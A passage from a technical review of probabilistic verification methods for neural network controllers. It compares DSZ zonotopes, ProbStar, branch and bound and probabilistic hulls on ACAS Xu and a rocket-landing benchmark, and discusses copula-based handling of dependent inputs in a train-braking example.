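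The explanation seems to be how the program restricts a Gaussian to a finite range. In the experiments on ACAS Xu, it first builds the weighted intervals for a Gaussian and then clips them to the input range without changing their weights, which moves all the probability beyond an edge onto the edge itself. In the small network, the edge for x₂ is at 1, three standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian exceeds this with probability 0.00135, so x₂ equals 1 with that probability after clipping. A violation also requires x₁ ≥ 1, which has probability 0.0668 because 1 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of x₁. The product of the two probabilities is about 0.00009, which is inside the reported range.

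Putot's program *DSZAnalysis* includes a script for the small network, which uses ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl for the input lists. In an example from that package's *API*, a Gaussian ends 3.09 standard deviations from its mean, a value it exceeds once in a thousand draws. With 1,000 intervals, the last one starts at this point, already beyond the edge of the box, so clipping shrinks it to the single value 1. The zonotopes built from it and from values of x₁ above 1 lie wholly inside the event, so the lower bound becomes positive. With 100 intervals, the last one starts at 2.33 standard deviations and clipping leaves the interval [0.78, 1] rather than a single value, so the lower bound in that row is 0.

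Goubault and Putot describe these inputs as truncated Gaussians, but truncation usually means something else. SigmaXL's *Input Distribution Truncation*, a help page for simulation software, defines a truncated distribution as the original distribution conditioned on staying within the range. Any value drawn outside the range is redrawn. This spreads the probability beyond the edges over the range in proportion to the original density, and no single value gets a positive probability.

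The probability that y₂ is at least 2 gives a second way to tell whether the program used clipping or truncation. It equals the probability that x₁ is at least 1, which is 0.0668 after clipping and (0.0668 − 0.00135)/0.9973, or 0.0656, after truncation. The reported range, [0.066, 0.067], contains only the first value. Both columns of the Gaussian row are therefore consistent with clipping but not with truncation.

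A program could truncate correctly by building the intervals from the percentiles of the conditional distribution. The last interval for x₂ would then always have nonzero width. With 1,000 intervals, the counting rule would give [0, 0.000066] for P(y₁ ≤ −2) and [0.065, 0.066] for P(y₂ ≥ 2).

The difference between clipping and truncation matters mainly for rare events. For the two inputs here, the probabilities they give for any event differ by at most 0.54 percentage points, since that is the probability that the inputs fall outside the box. With five independent inputs, each cut off at three standard deviations, the limit rises to about 1.3 points. This is negligible if a network fails 20% of the time, but not if an engineer wants to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

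The clipped result doesn't hold for the original Gaussian either. If x₂ can exceed 1, a few more inputs lead to y₁ ≤ −2, and the probability of that outcome is about 0.00012, slightly above the reported upper bound. A sound bound for the full Gaussian must include the probability of falling outside the box, 0.0054, which is far larger than the reported bound. Goubault and Putot regard support for unbounded inputs as mostly a matter of implementation, because the lists of intervals can already represent them.

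### Zonotopes that end exactly at the limit

Another upper bound in the table is smaller than the algorithm's rule allows. With 1,000 uniform intervals per input, 251 of the million zonotopes extend exactly to y₁ = −2. They come from the boxes in which x₂ can equal 1 and x₁ can be at least 1. They all touch the event y₁ ≤ −2, so the upper bound should be 0.000251, but the reported bound is 0.000003, the weight of only three zonotopes. With 100 intervals, 26 zonotopes touch the event, but the reported bound of 0.0014 is the weight of 14.

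Rounding is the most likely cause. If floating-point arithmetic puts the endpoint of a range at −1.9999999999999998 instead of −2, the program treats the zonotope as missing the event. This is harmless here because the exact probability is 0. After clipping, however, x₂ equals 1 with positive probability and y₁ equals −2 exactly in about 0.009% of cases, so the same error could produce an upper bound below the true value. Rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up would prevent this.

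### The number of zonotopes

The number of zonotopes is the product of the inputs' interval counts. Using ten times as many intervals per input produces 100 times as many zonotopes for a network with two inputs, but 100,000 times as many for a network with five.

The list doesn't grow after the algorithm builds it, so the DSZ doesn't need the merging that plain weighted intervals need. A deeper network only makes each zonotope larger, by one noise symbol for every ReLU that needs an approximation. The zonotopes also don't interact, so a program could process them in parallel, although Goubault and Putot's doesn't.

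The number of intervals can differ between inputs. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, Goubault and Putot divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 zonotopes. They chose these numbers by hand, giving more intervals to inputs with wider ranges. For two other properties they used 5, 20, 1, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 3,000 zonotopes. An input with a single interval contributes only its range, so its distribution has no effect on the result, but the bounds remain sound.

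A fixed grid wastes much of this effort. In the small network, two of the original four zonotopes already prove that no input with x₁ ≤ 0 leads to a bad output. With 1,000 intervals per input, the algorithm still analyses 500,000 zonotopes in that half of the box. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as PV avoid this by splitting only the boxes they haven't settled.

Goubault and Putot also wrote a simple refinement loop that chooses the number of intervals for each input automatically. It starts with one interval per input, estimates which inputs affect the result most, and divides those more finely until the probability range is narrow enough. But each new cut still runs through the entire box, including parts where the answer is already known.

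## Results on aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing

With two inputs, the analysis can take only three seconds even when the DSZ contains a million zonotopes. Two benchmarks, one with five inputs and the other with nine, are harder. Published results from other probabilistic verifiers are available for both.

### The networks and their inputs

ACAS Xu warns crewless aircraft of possible collisions. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left before two aircraft lose vertical separation. A network's name, such as 1-6, gives the number of the previous advisory and then that of the time value. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs five scores, for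 "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

The properties come from *Reluplex* (2017). Property 2 covers intruders that are far away and much slower. A network violates it by giving "clear of conflict" the highest score, which makes doing nothing the worst option. Properties 3 and 4 cover intruders straight ahead, and a network violates them by giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

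The second benchmark is a controller that lands the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket on a sea platform in simulation. Its nine inputs are the rocket's position, velocity, tilt and rotation rate, and the three previous control actions. The network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each and three outputs: the main engine's thrust, its angle, and the thrust of the side nozzles. The first property is that when the rocket is tilting to the right, at least one of the last two outputs must be negative to counteract the tilt. The second is the mirror image for tilting to the left.

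In the comparison with ProbStar, Goubault and colleagues gave each input an independent Gaussian distribution, centred on the midpoint of its range and truncated at the ends of the range, three standard deviations from the centre. They based these distributions on the input ranges in each property, not on flight data. A 2% failure rate for property 2 therefore applies to this artificial mixture of distant, slow intruders, not to real encounters.

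### DSZ against ProbStar

ProbStar ran in two modes. With a pruning threshold of 10⁻⁵ it returns a range, and without pruning it returns one estimate. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a network violates property 2, with times in seconds:

| Network | DSZ | Time | ProbStar, pruned | Time | ProbStar, unpruned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0–2.0 | 46 | 0.0003–5.3 | 207 | 0.0019 | 1,424 |
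| 2-2 | 0.42–8.1 | 48 | 1.95–9.4 | 299 | 3.5 | 2,103 |
| 2-9 | 0–7.7 | 51 | 0.03–10.7 | 505 | 0.10 | 4,561 |
| 3-1 | 1.65–8.8 | 44 | 3.05–7.3 | 203 | 4.5 | 1,086 |
| 3-6 | 1.67–11.1 | 52 | 2.1–10.7 | 452 | 3.4 | 5,224 |
| 3-7 | 0.006–13.6 | 44 | 0.23–7.5 | 331 | 0.40 | 2,598 |
| 4-1 | 0.001–5.4 | 41 | 0.10–7.2 | 305 | 0.23 | 1,871 |
| 4-7 | 1.3–10.6 | 44 | 2.1–10.8 | 419 | 4.1 | 3,408 |
| 5-3 | 0–3.9 | 40 | 0.0000002–3.3 | 140 | 0.0000002 | 419 |

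Every DSZ range contains ProbStar's unpruned estimate. The DSZ range is narrower than the pruned ProbStar range on networks 1-6, 2-9 and 4-1, and wider on the other six. The widths differ most on 3-7, where the DSZ range spans 13.6 percentage points and the ProbStar range spans 7.3. The average widths are almost equal, at 7.4 points for DSZ and 7.0 for ProbStar.

DSZ's running times hardly vary because it sends the same 600,000 boxes through every network. ProbStar's running time depends on how many branches a network produces, so its pruned runs ranged from 140 to 505 seconds.

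On the rocket controllers, DSZ was both tighter and faster in all four cases:

| Network, property | DSZ | Time | ProbStar, pruned | Time | ProbStar, unpruned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right tilt | 0–3.4 | 78 | 0–6.7 | 1,159 | 0.000008 | 5,904 |
| 0, left tilt | 0–1.4 | 84 | 0–10.5 | 2,216 | 0 | 13,133 |
| 1, right tilt | 0–2.0 | 81 | 0–5.4 | 1,230 | 0.000009 | 5,164 |
| 1, left tilt | 0–0.055 | 69 | 0–1.6 | 449 | 0 | 1,496 |

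DSZ used about 1.8 million zonotopes here. It kept that number manageable by cutting six of the inputs into 7 to 17 intervals each and leaving the rest almost whole. (The published list of interval counts has 11 entries for nine inputs. The two extra entries are probably among those equal to 1, which don't affect the total.)

Goubault and colleagues report one network for property 3 (1-7) and one for property 4 (1-9). DSZ gives a probability of exactly 100% for both, in a quarter of a second or less. The formula they check describes the output to avoid, so 100% means that both networks violate their property over the whole input range. They advise "clear of conflict" for every intruder straight ahead that the property covers.

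### Time and accuracy on the same computer

The published ProbStar times come from a somewhat faster computer and used up to eight processor cores, while DSZ ran on a laptop without parallel processing. Goubault and colleagues also reran ProbStar on that laptop, for property 2 on network 1-6:

| | Published | 8 cores | 4 cores | 1 core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, time (s) | 207 | 425 | 489 | 1,489 |
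| Unpruned, time (s) | 1,424 | 3,614 | 5,045 | 12,542 |
| Unpruned, estimate | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The fairest speed comparison is between DSZ and the times in the last column. On one core of the same laptop, DSZ was 32 times as fast as pruned ProbStar, but going by the published times it would be only 4.5 times as fast. For the rocket, a rerun of pruned ProbStar on four cores took 1,351 seconds, about 17 times as long as DSZ.

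The last row is more troubling because the estimates differ by a factor of nearly three across core counts, which cannot change the probability that a network fails. ProbStar's sets are exact without pruning, so the variation must come from the step that integrates the Gaussian over each polytope.

ProbStar's results for Property 4 contain a larger error. This property fixes the intruder's heading, so only four inputs vary. Four independent Gaussians all stay within three standard deviations of their means 98.92% of the time, and ProbStar's unpruned result for network 1-9 is also 98.92%. This agrees with DSZ's finding that every input in the range gives the bad output, provided that ProbStar leaves out the probability beyond the cut-offs instead of rescaling the rest to 100%. But ProbStar's pruned range for the same problem is 97.96% to 98.00%, so at least one of the two results is wrong.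 The gap between them is at least 0.92 percentage points, about 500 times the total failure probability that ProbStar reports for network 1-6.

DSZ instead moves the probability beyond the cut-offs onto the edges of the box, so the two methods bound slightly different quantities. With five inputs, 1.34% of the Gaussian probability lies outside the box, which is large compared with DSZ's bound of 2.0% for network 1-6.

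### Choosing the intervals automatically

Goubault and colleagues picked the interval counts by hand, but they used the same counts for all networks with the same property rather than tuning each case separately. A user with a new network would still have to find suitable counts first.

The refinement loop removes the need to choose the interval counts by hand. On network 1-6, it stopped once the range was less than 5 percentage points wide. It took 112 seconds in total and ended with 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5 intervals, close to the hand-picked 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5. The resulting range was 0 to 2.8%. Its upper bound is looser than the 2.0% from the manual choice and took more than twice as long to compute, but it is still about half of pruned ProbStar's. One run on one network is weak evidence for the loop, especially as ProbStar did better than DSZ on several other networks.

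### Branch and bound on other ACAS Xu networks

Boetius and colleagues also bounded the probability of violating property 2, but with uniform inputs and on networks 4-3, 4-9 and 5-8, none of which appear in the DSZ comparison. Their branch-and-bound algorithm updates its range as it runs, so they could report it at several times. An older tool, ProVe_SLR, computes the exact percentage of violating inputs but needs hours:

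| Network | Exact (ProVe_SLR) | Time for exact result | Branch and bound after 1 h | After 1 min | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 1.43 | 8 h 46 min | 1.12–1.75 | 0.61–2.26 | 0.17–2.92 |
| 4-9 | 0.15 | 12 h 21 min | 0.08–0.29 | 0.00–1.55 | 0.00–3.31 |
| 5-8 | 2.20 | 4 h 35 min | 1.97–2.57 | 1.55–3.10 | 0.90–4.13 |

After one minute on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the ranges were about 1.6 points wide. DSZ took slightly less time and left between 2 and 13.6 points undecided. This suggests an advantage for branch and bound, but the results aren't directly comparable. Gaussian inputs put most of their probability near the middle of the box, so the same undecided region can contain much more or much less probability than under a uniform distribution.

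The comparison with ε-ProVe, a sampling method, is fairer because both tools ran on the same computer with the same networks and input distribution. ε-ProVe returns an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. On networks 4-3 and 5-8, branch and bound found lower, guaranteed upper bounds within 10 seconds, while ε-ProVe needed about a minute. On 4-9, ε-ProVe reached a bound of 0.73% in 20 seconds, which branch and bound had not matched after a minute. Branch and bound found a tighter bound in less time on 13 of 36 networks.

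Boetius and colleagues also studied how network 1-1 responds to small changes in two of its inputs. They bounded the probability of each of the five advisories around 25 reference points, 125 problems in total. The average time was 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes reported for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that ran on better hardware. These problems are much easier than property 2 because only two inputs vary.

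### Probabilistic hulls on the same nine networks

Li and colleagues used the same nine networks and Gaussians as the DSZ comparison. Their paper describes the bad event as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score. This must be a slip or a change of sign, because on eight of the nine networks their ProbStar bounds agree with the published bounds for it having the highest score. On the other network, 1-6, their lower bound is a thousand times the published value.

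To get bounds for Gaussians that are not cut off, they count the 1.34% outside the box as undecided for ProbStar. They seem to have done the same for their own method. On two easy networks with tanh activations it left 1.35 and 1.36 points undecided, which is almost exactly the probability outside the box. Subtracting 1.34 points from their results gives a reasonable comparison of how much each method leaves undecided inside it:

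| Network | Hulls | ProbStar, pruned | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 3-1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 3-7 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Average of all nine | 3.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

The hulls were tighter than both other methods on all nine networks, but they were not faster than DSZ. They took between 47 and 386 seconds with a graphics processor and between 124 and 1,818 seconds without parallel processing, while DSZ took at most 52 seconds. The computers differed, and Li and colleagues' times also leave out the work of first trying 250 combinations of settings on network 1-6.

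Their ProbStar times are less trustworthy. The time without parallel processing is 8.996 times the parallel time on all nine networks, which suggests that they calculated one from the other. In the rocket results, two different problems have the same parallel ProbStar time to the millisecond.

Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks. They required it to continue until no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, and they give no bounds for the runs that timed out. Boetius and colleagues' results show that branch and bound can produce useful bounds within a minute, while still far from meeting that condition.

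In a separate test with tanh networks, Li and colleagues stopped both methods after 30 minutes and did report bounds. Branch and bound left 1.6 to 23 percentage points undecided, and the hulls left 1.35 to 7.8. The tanh networks were trained to copy the original networks' outputs, but their failure rates can differ. Network 3-1 violates property 2 between 2.8% and 7.7% of the time, but its tanh copy does so at most 1.35%.

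For the rocket, Li and colleagues raised the pruning threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Their parallel runs took 13 to 34 seconds and left 65, 27, 23 and 8 points undecided, in the order of the rocket table above. The DSZ ranges are at least 11 times narrower, but the threshold accounts for much of this. On the first problem, ProbStar left 72 points undecided at 10⁻³ and 6.7 at 10⁻⁵. The hulls might improve as much with a finer threshold, but the runs would take longer.

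### Measuring looseness with samples

All of these comparisons use precisely known distributions, because the other tools accept nothing else. They therefore don't test the main reason for using DSZ, its ability to handle distributions known only within bounds. They also make its looseness easy to see, because the whole width of a range then comes from the method, whereas with a p-box part of the width comes from uncertainty about the input distribution.

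The sampling method of Chwiałkowski and colleagues can help separate these two sources. They work out how to sample from a p-box without losing information and how to build coverings for arbitrary p-boxes. A covering is a finite set with a member close to each member of a larger set, and their error bounds hold only if the covering is dense enough.

The earlier small-network example, with a uniform x₁ and an independent x₂ of unknown distribution, shows why density matters. The DSZ upper bound for P(y₁ ≤ −1.5) never fell below 50%. If x₂ always equals 0.8, the probability is 32.5%, so the true worst case lies between 32.5% and 50%, and the bound could be loose by up to 17.5 percentage points. If x₂ always equals 1, the probability is 37.5%, which reduces the possible looseness to 12.5 points.

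A user who doesn't know that x₂ = 1 is the worst case can try evenly spaced values of x₂. Near the worst case, the probability changes by a quarter as much as x₂ does, so if every possible value is within 0.1 of a tested value, the samples miss the worst-case probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. Without such an error bound, samples give only a minimum width for the range, so a verifier's range may look looser than it is.

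On ACAS Xu, Chwiałkowski and colleagues found their approach practical both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how conservative the DSZ bounds are.

### Rare failures

The guaranteed DSZ bound of 2.0% for network 1-6 is low enough if the requirement is that at most one input in 20 leads to a violation. This also holds for the original Gaussians, where adding the 1.34% outside the box raises the bound to 3.3%. But the bound is far too high to verify a requirement of one in a million. ProbStar estimates the true rate at between about one in 50,000 and one in 150,000, so the DSZ bound is 1,000 to 3,000 times higher than that. On network 5-3, the DSZ bound is about 20 million times ProbStar's estimate.

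ProbStar's estimates suggest that network 3-1 fails over 2,000 times as often as 1-6, but the guaranteed DSZ ranges are too wide to show which is safer. The ranges are 1.65% to 8.8% for 3-1 and 0 to 2.0% for 1-6, so both networks could fail at the same rate. The hulls do separate them, with a failure rate of at most 1.5% for 1-6 and at least 2.8% for 3-1.

Lower bounds are more useful for rare events, because a small positive lower bound is enough to reject a strict requirement. After an hour, branch and bound proved that network 4-9 violates property 2 for at least 0.08% of uniform inputs, so the network fails a requirement of at most one violation per million inputs, however loose the upper bound is. With DSZ, the probability moved onto the edges must first be subtracted from the lower bound. Subtracting 1.34 percentage points still leaves lower bounds of about 0.3% for 3-1 and 3-6, but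 no positive lower bound for 2-2 or 4-7.

Proving that a failure is rare is much harder, because the verifier has to determine the outcome for inputs that carry almost all of the probability. In Boetius and colleagues' results, running for one hour instead of one minute made the ranges only 2.6 to 7.4 times narrower. A fixed grid is likely to narrow them more slowly. If the DSZ range shrinks in proportion to the width of the boxes, as it did for the small network, reducing it from 2.0% to 0.2% on network 1-6 would take 100,000 times as many zonotopes, or almost eight weeks on the same laptop.

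Plain simulation takes far less computation for such a small network. If ProbStar's estimates for 1-6 are right, a million random inputs would produce between 7 and 19 violations on average, enough to estimate a rough failure rate with a statistical confidence level. For such rare failures, an engineer currently has to choose between a guaranteed bound that is far too high and a realistic estimate without a guarantee.

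ProbStar's unpruned estimate of the failure probability for left tilt is 0 on both rocket controllers, which suggests that no input in the range leads to a bad output. If so, a complete verifier could prove this without using the input distribution, so it makes sense to try ordinary verification before computing probabilities.

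## Inputs that depend on one another

The DSZ's guarantee holds only for independent inputs. In the small network, wrongly assuming independence can make a 25% risk look like 6.25%. Plain weighted intervals can allow for every possible dependence, but then an engineer who knows how the inputs are related cannot use that knowledge. In January 2026, Goubault and colleagues presented a method that includes the dependence in the input description as a copula.

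### Copulas

A copula is the joint CDF of variables that are each uniform on [0, 1]. Sklar's theorem states that every joint CDF can be written as

F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the individual CDFs and C is a copula. F₁ and F₂ convert each value into its percentile, and C describes which percentiles occur together. The same copula can therefore join uniform, Gaussian or any other marginals.

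If the inputs are independent, C(u, v) = uv. If both are always at the same percentile, as when x₂ = x₁/2, C(u, v) = min(u, v). If they are always at opposite percentiles, as when x₂ = −x₁/2, C(u, v) = max(0, u + v − 1). The last two formulas are the Fréchet bounds given earlier, and every copula of two variables lies between them.

A copula also determines the probability that two variables fall in given percentile ranges. For u₁ to u₂ and v₁ to v₂, this probability is the copula's volume on the rectangle:

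V = C(u₂, v₂) − C(u₂, v₁) − C(u₁, v₂) + C(u₁, v₁).

A bad output of the small network (y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2) requires both uniform inputs to be in their top quarter. The rectangle is [0.75, 1] × [0.75, 1], and its volume is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + C(0.75, 0.75):

| Dependence | C(0.75, 0.75) | Probability of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite percentiles | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.5625 | 6.25% |
| Same percentile | 0.75 | 25% |

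Gray and colleagues point out that a correlation coefficient does not fully determine the dependence between inputs. If x₂ equals x₁/2 half of the time and is independent of x₁ otherwise, the correlation is 0.5 and the probability of a bad output is 15.6%. If x₂ instead equals x₁/2 three quarters of the time and −x₁/2 otherwise, the correlation is again 0.5 and both inputs are still uniform, but the probability is 18.75%.

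### Weights from a copula

Each interval in an input's list covers a range of percentiles. With four equal weights, for example, the second interval covers percentiles 25 to 50. A combination of one interval per input covers a rectangle of percentiles, and the combination's weight is the copula's volume on that rectangle. For independent inputs, this weight is the product of the intervals' separate weights, which the DSZ uses.

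Gray and colleagues developed this step for systems that change over time. In one of their examples, one variable has five intervals and the other has three. Their dependence is a Gaussian copula, the kind found between jointly Gaussian variables, with a correlation of −0.8. The pair of lowest intervals gets a weight of 0.2%, while the first variable's lowest interval paired with the second's highest gets 16.7%. If the variables were independent, both pairs would get 6.7%.

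The method still works when the marginals are imprecise. By the same argument as for a single input, each value lies in the interval that covers its percentile, whichever CDF in the p-box is true. The copula gives the probability of each combination of percentiles, and therefore the weight of the corresponding box. The guarantee covers only distributions with exactly the dependence that the copula describes.

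The volumes must also be computed correctly, which is easy for the three copulas in the table but not for a Gaussian one. A drafting note in a 2022 preprint by Gray and colleagues reads, "Everything is rigorous except the evaluation of the Gaussian copula." They used a standard numerical routine whose results are not guaranteed and can vary between runs. A bound computed from these volumes is therefore not guaranteed unless the program also bounds the routine's error.

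### Carrying the weights through a layer

Goubault and colleagues call their lists coupled DSIs because a copula joins them. For an affine layer, the program uses interval arithmetic to compute an interval for every neuron from each combination of input intervals. It records in an index map where each combination ended up, and the next layer uses the map to match the intervals of different neurons that belong together.

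In the small network, let z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ be the values that enter the ReLUs. With uniform, independent inputs and two intervals each, there are four combinations, all with weight 0.25:

| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | [−3, 0] |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 1] | [−3, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | [0, 3] | [−1, 2] |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [0, 3] |

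The plain algorithm keeps the two right-hand columns as separate lists, so it must allow z₁ to be in [0, 3] while z₂ is in [−3, 0], although no row contains that pair. The index map keeps the rows together. A different copula for the inputs would change only the weights, not the intervals. With x₂ = x₁/2, for instance, the first and last rows would each have weight 0.5 and the other two would have weight 0.

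After each layer, the program adds up the weights to get a new copula for that layer's neurons. This copula is exact only as a record of which intervals go together, although Goubault and colleagues describe it as exact at the grid points. In the table, no row has both z₁ and z₂ in their lowest intervals, so the new copula gives a probability of 0 that both are in their lowest quarter. The true probability is 12.5%, because the intervals overlap and a value in the lowest quarter need not come from the lowest interval. Bounds on output events are still valid, because every weight stays with intervals that contain the actual values. But the copula is only an approximation when used to interpret the network, which Goubault and colleagues list as one of its advantages.

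With weights for output combinations, the program can also check properties with several conditions by counting the combinations that meet all of them. Separate lists would require Fréchet's inequalities.

### Why ReLU causes trouble

A strictly increasing activation, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), changes the values but not their percentiles. The copula therefore stays the same, and the program only has to apply the function to both ends of each interval.

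A ReLU turns all negative values into 0. In the small network, h₂ is 0 for half of the inputs, so its CDF jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 0 and never takes a value in between. Sklar's theorem determines the copula only at values that the CDFs take. Many copulas that differ between 0 and 0.5 therefore describe the same joint distribution, and if a program used one of them to divide up the probability, the choice would be arbitrary.

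With weighted intervals, even the size of the jump is uncertain. In the table above, z₂ is certain to be at most 0 in one row and could be at most 0 in all four, so its probability of becoming 0 is somewhere between 0.25 and 1.

The program avoids the undefined part by merging all intervals that could contain 0 or negative values into a single interval. This interval runs from 0 to the highest of their upper ends and has their total weight. The program then needs the copula only at the merged interval's upper end and above. Merging is sound because the merged interval contains every value that the original intervals allowed after the ReLU.

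The loss of precision can be large. All four intervals for z₁ contain 0, so h₁ is left with the single interval [0, 3], which has weight 1. The same happens to h₂, so y₂ lies in [0, 6] and the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 could be anything from 0 to 1.

Merging is necessary to keep the copula well defined, but the bounds would be sound without merging. A program could drop the copula after the first layer and carry the four weighted rows through the network as boxes. In the first two rows y₂ is at most 1, so the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 would be at most 0.5, the same bound the DSZ gives.

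### Results on the small network

Goubault and colleagues compared plain lists, coupled lists and the DSZ on the probability that y₂ ≥ 2. The exact answer is 0.25 for uniform inputs and about 0.066 for Gaussian ones:

| Inputs | Intervals per input | Plain lists | Coupled lists | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Uniform | 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.35] | [0.2, 0.3] |
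| Uniform | 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0.23, 0.27] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| Uniform | 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0.248, 0.252] | [0.25, 0.251] |
| Gaussian | 10 | [0, 0.27] | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.1] |
| Gaussian | 100 | [0, 0.186] | [0.05, 0.23] | [0.06, 0.07] |
| Gaussian | 1,000 | [0.003, 0.182] | [0.064, 0.093] | [0.066, 0.067] |

For uniform inputs, the coupled lists remove almost all of the error that remains in plain lists however many intervals are used. They are still slightly looser than the DSZ because they use interval arithmetic. Where both ReLUs are active, y₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂), so x₂ cancels, but interval arithmetic does not account for this. With 1,000 intervals, the coupled lists took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the DSZ.

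With ten Gaussian intervals, the coupled bound is much worse than the plain one. Goubault and colleagues do not explain why, but merging is the likely cause. The outermost intervals of a Gaussian are wide because little probability is spread over a long tail. The last interval for x₁ is about [0.85, 2] and the first for x₂ is about [−1, −0.43], so their sum lies in [−0.15, 1.57]. The program has to merge this interval with the other intervals that contain 0, and the merged interval extends to 1.57.

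Of the 100 combinations, 44 then have both hidden values in [0, 1.57], which allows y₂ to reach 3.1. In some of these, x₁ is in its lowest interval and the true y₂ cannot exceed 0.15. Plain lists don't need merging, so an interval that ends at 0.15 still ends there. Uniform inputs have no long tails, and their merged interval ends at 0.6, so two values from it cannot add up to 2.

Wide tails may be only part of the explanation. Applying the merging rule by hand to the ten Gaussian intervals gives an upper bound of about 0.8, so the program probably made the lists coarser in some other way as well. With 100 intervals, the coupled upper bound is still worse than the plain one, although the coupled lower bound is much better. Both bounds are better only with 1,000 intervals.

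None of these tests measures the effect of dependent inputs, because the DSZ accepts only independent ones. Even if the inputs were dependent, the correct answer for y₂ ≥ 2 would be the same under any copula, because that event is equivalent to x₁ ≥ 1. The results do show that the method can follow the dependence that the network creates between its neurons. The event that y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2 would be a better test of dependent inputs, because its probability ranges from 0 to 25% depending on the copula.

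### Networks that tell a train to brake

Goubault and colleagues also used the method on a train-braking problem from Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*. A train moves at speed v towards a stopped train on the same track, in a simplified version of the European Train Control System. It can slow down by at most 0.7 metres per second squared and must stop at least 400 metres short. It should therefore brake if

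v² > 1.4 × (gap − 400),

where the gap is in metres and the speed in metres per second. A network receives the two positions and the speed, and has one output for braking and one for not braking. It advises braking if the braking output is at least as large as the other.

Grundt and colleagues trained 16 sigmoid networks with two to five hidden layers on 200,000 generated examples. They used iSAT, a solver that combines logical search with interval arithmetic, to check whether a network always advises braking. The best version of the solver, which has a special rule for the sigmoid, finished 36 of 64 runs within a four-hour limit. In a separate test, the gap was at most 400 metres and the speed between 20 and 80 metres per second, so braking was always right. The solver proved that 6 of the 16 networks always advise braking under these conditions.

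For their own experiments, Goubault and colleagues used sigmoid networks with one to eight layers, which need no merging. They adapted four scenarios from Grundt and colleagues:

| Scenario | Train positions (m) | Speed (m/s) | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both between 0 and 50,000 | 0 to 150 | Varies |
| B | As in A, with one train ahead of the other | 0 to 150 | Varies |
| C | 15,000 and 35,000 | 25 to 150 | Never brake |
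| D | Both between 0 and 800 | 25 to 150 | Always brake |

The braking rule confirms the advice for C and D. In C, the train needs about 16,100 metres to stop from its highest speed and has 19,600 metres available. In D, it needs 446 metres even from its lowest speed and has at most 400 metres.

In A and B, the probability that the network advises braking is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because a good network advises braking for some inputs and not for others. Suppose the moving train is behind the stopped one, every permitted pair of positions is equally likely, and the speed is uniform. A network that followed the rule perfectly would then advise braking about 21% of the time in scenario B. If a verifier proved that a network's probability was below 10% or above 40%, that network would clearly have learned something other than the rule.

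Scenario B contains a linear constraint, which the method doesn't accept directly. One way to include it is to condition on it, as described earlier, and convert the result into marginals and a copula. If the two positions start out independent and uniform, and only pairs in the right order are kept, the train ahead is in the first half of the track with probability 1/4, and the train behind is in the second half with probability 1/4. Under independence, both would happen together with probability 1/16, but the copula now includes the constraint and gives this combination probability 0, because the trains would be in the wrong order. Boxes that cross the line where the positions are equal still contain some forbidden pairs, but finer intervals reduce their probability.

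The conversion works less well when the marginals are imprecise. If the train behind may be up to 1,000 metres further along than assumed, it can overtake a train that was 500 metres ahead under the same copula. The constraint then fails for some distributions in the set.

(Goubault and colleagues write the constraint in B as x₁ > x₂, but in C they place x₁ at 15,000 metres and x₂ at 35,000. In the original version of C, the moving train is the one at 15,000, so one of the scenarios seems to have the trains swapped.)

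For every network and scenario, Goubault and colleagues bounded the probability that the network advises braking, both with precise uniform inputs and with imprecise Gaussian inputs. They published the results only as plots, without numerical bounds or running times. The experiments show that the method can run on eight-layer networks and with distributions known only within bounds, which most earlier verifiers cannot accept. They are not enough to determine how much precision the method loses on deeper networks, where Goubault and colleagues expect the wrapping effect to worsen.

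A low probability of braking in scenario D would also need careful interpretation. The training data of Grundt and colleagues contained no speeds above 83.4 metres per second and no gaps below 400 metres. If the newer networks learned from similar data and the inputs are uniformly distributed, more than half of the speeds in D and seven eighths of the position pairs would fall outside the range of the training data. A verifier can still prove how often such a network advises braking, since the proof does not depend on the training data.

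### When the dependence is only partly known

Engineers rarely know a copula exactly. In June 2026 Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues extended the method to dependence known only within bounds. This makes the weights uncertain too, so the extended method replaces each weighted list with an interval belief structure, which gives each interval a lower and an upper weight. At least one choice of weights within these limits must add up to 1.

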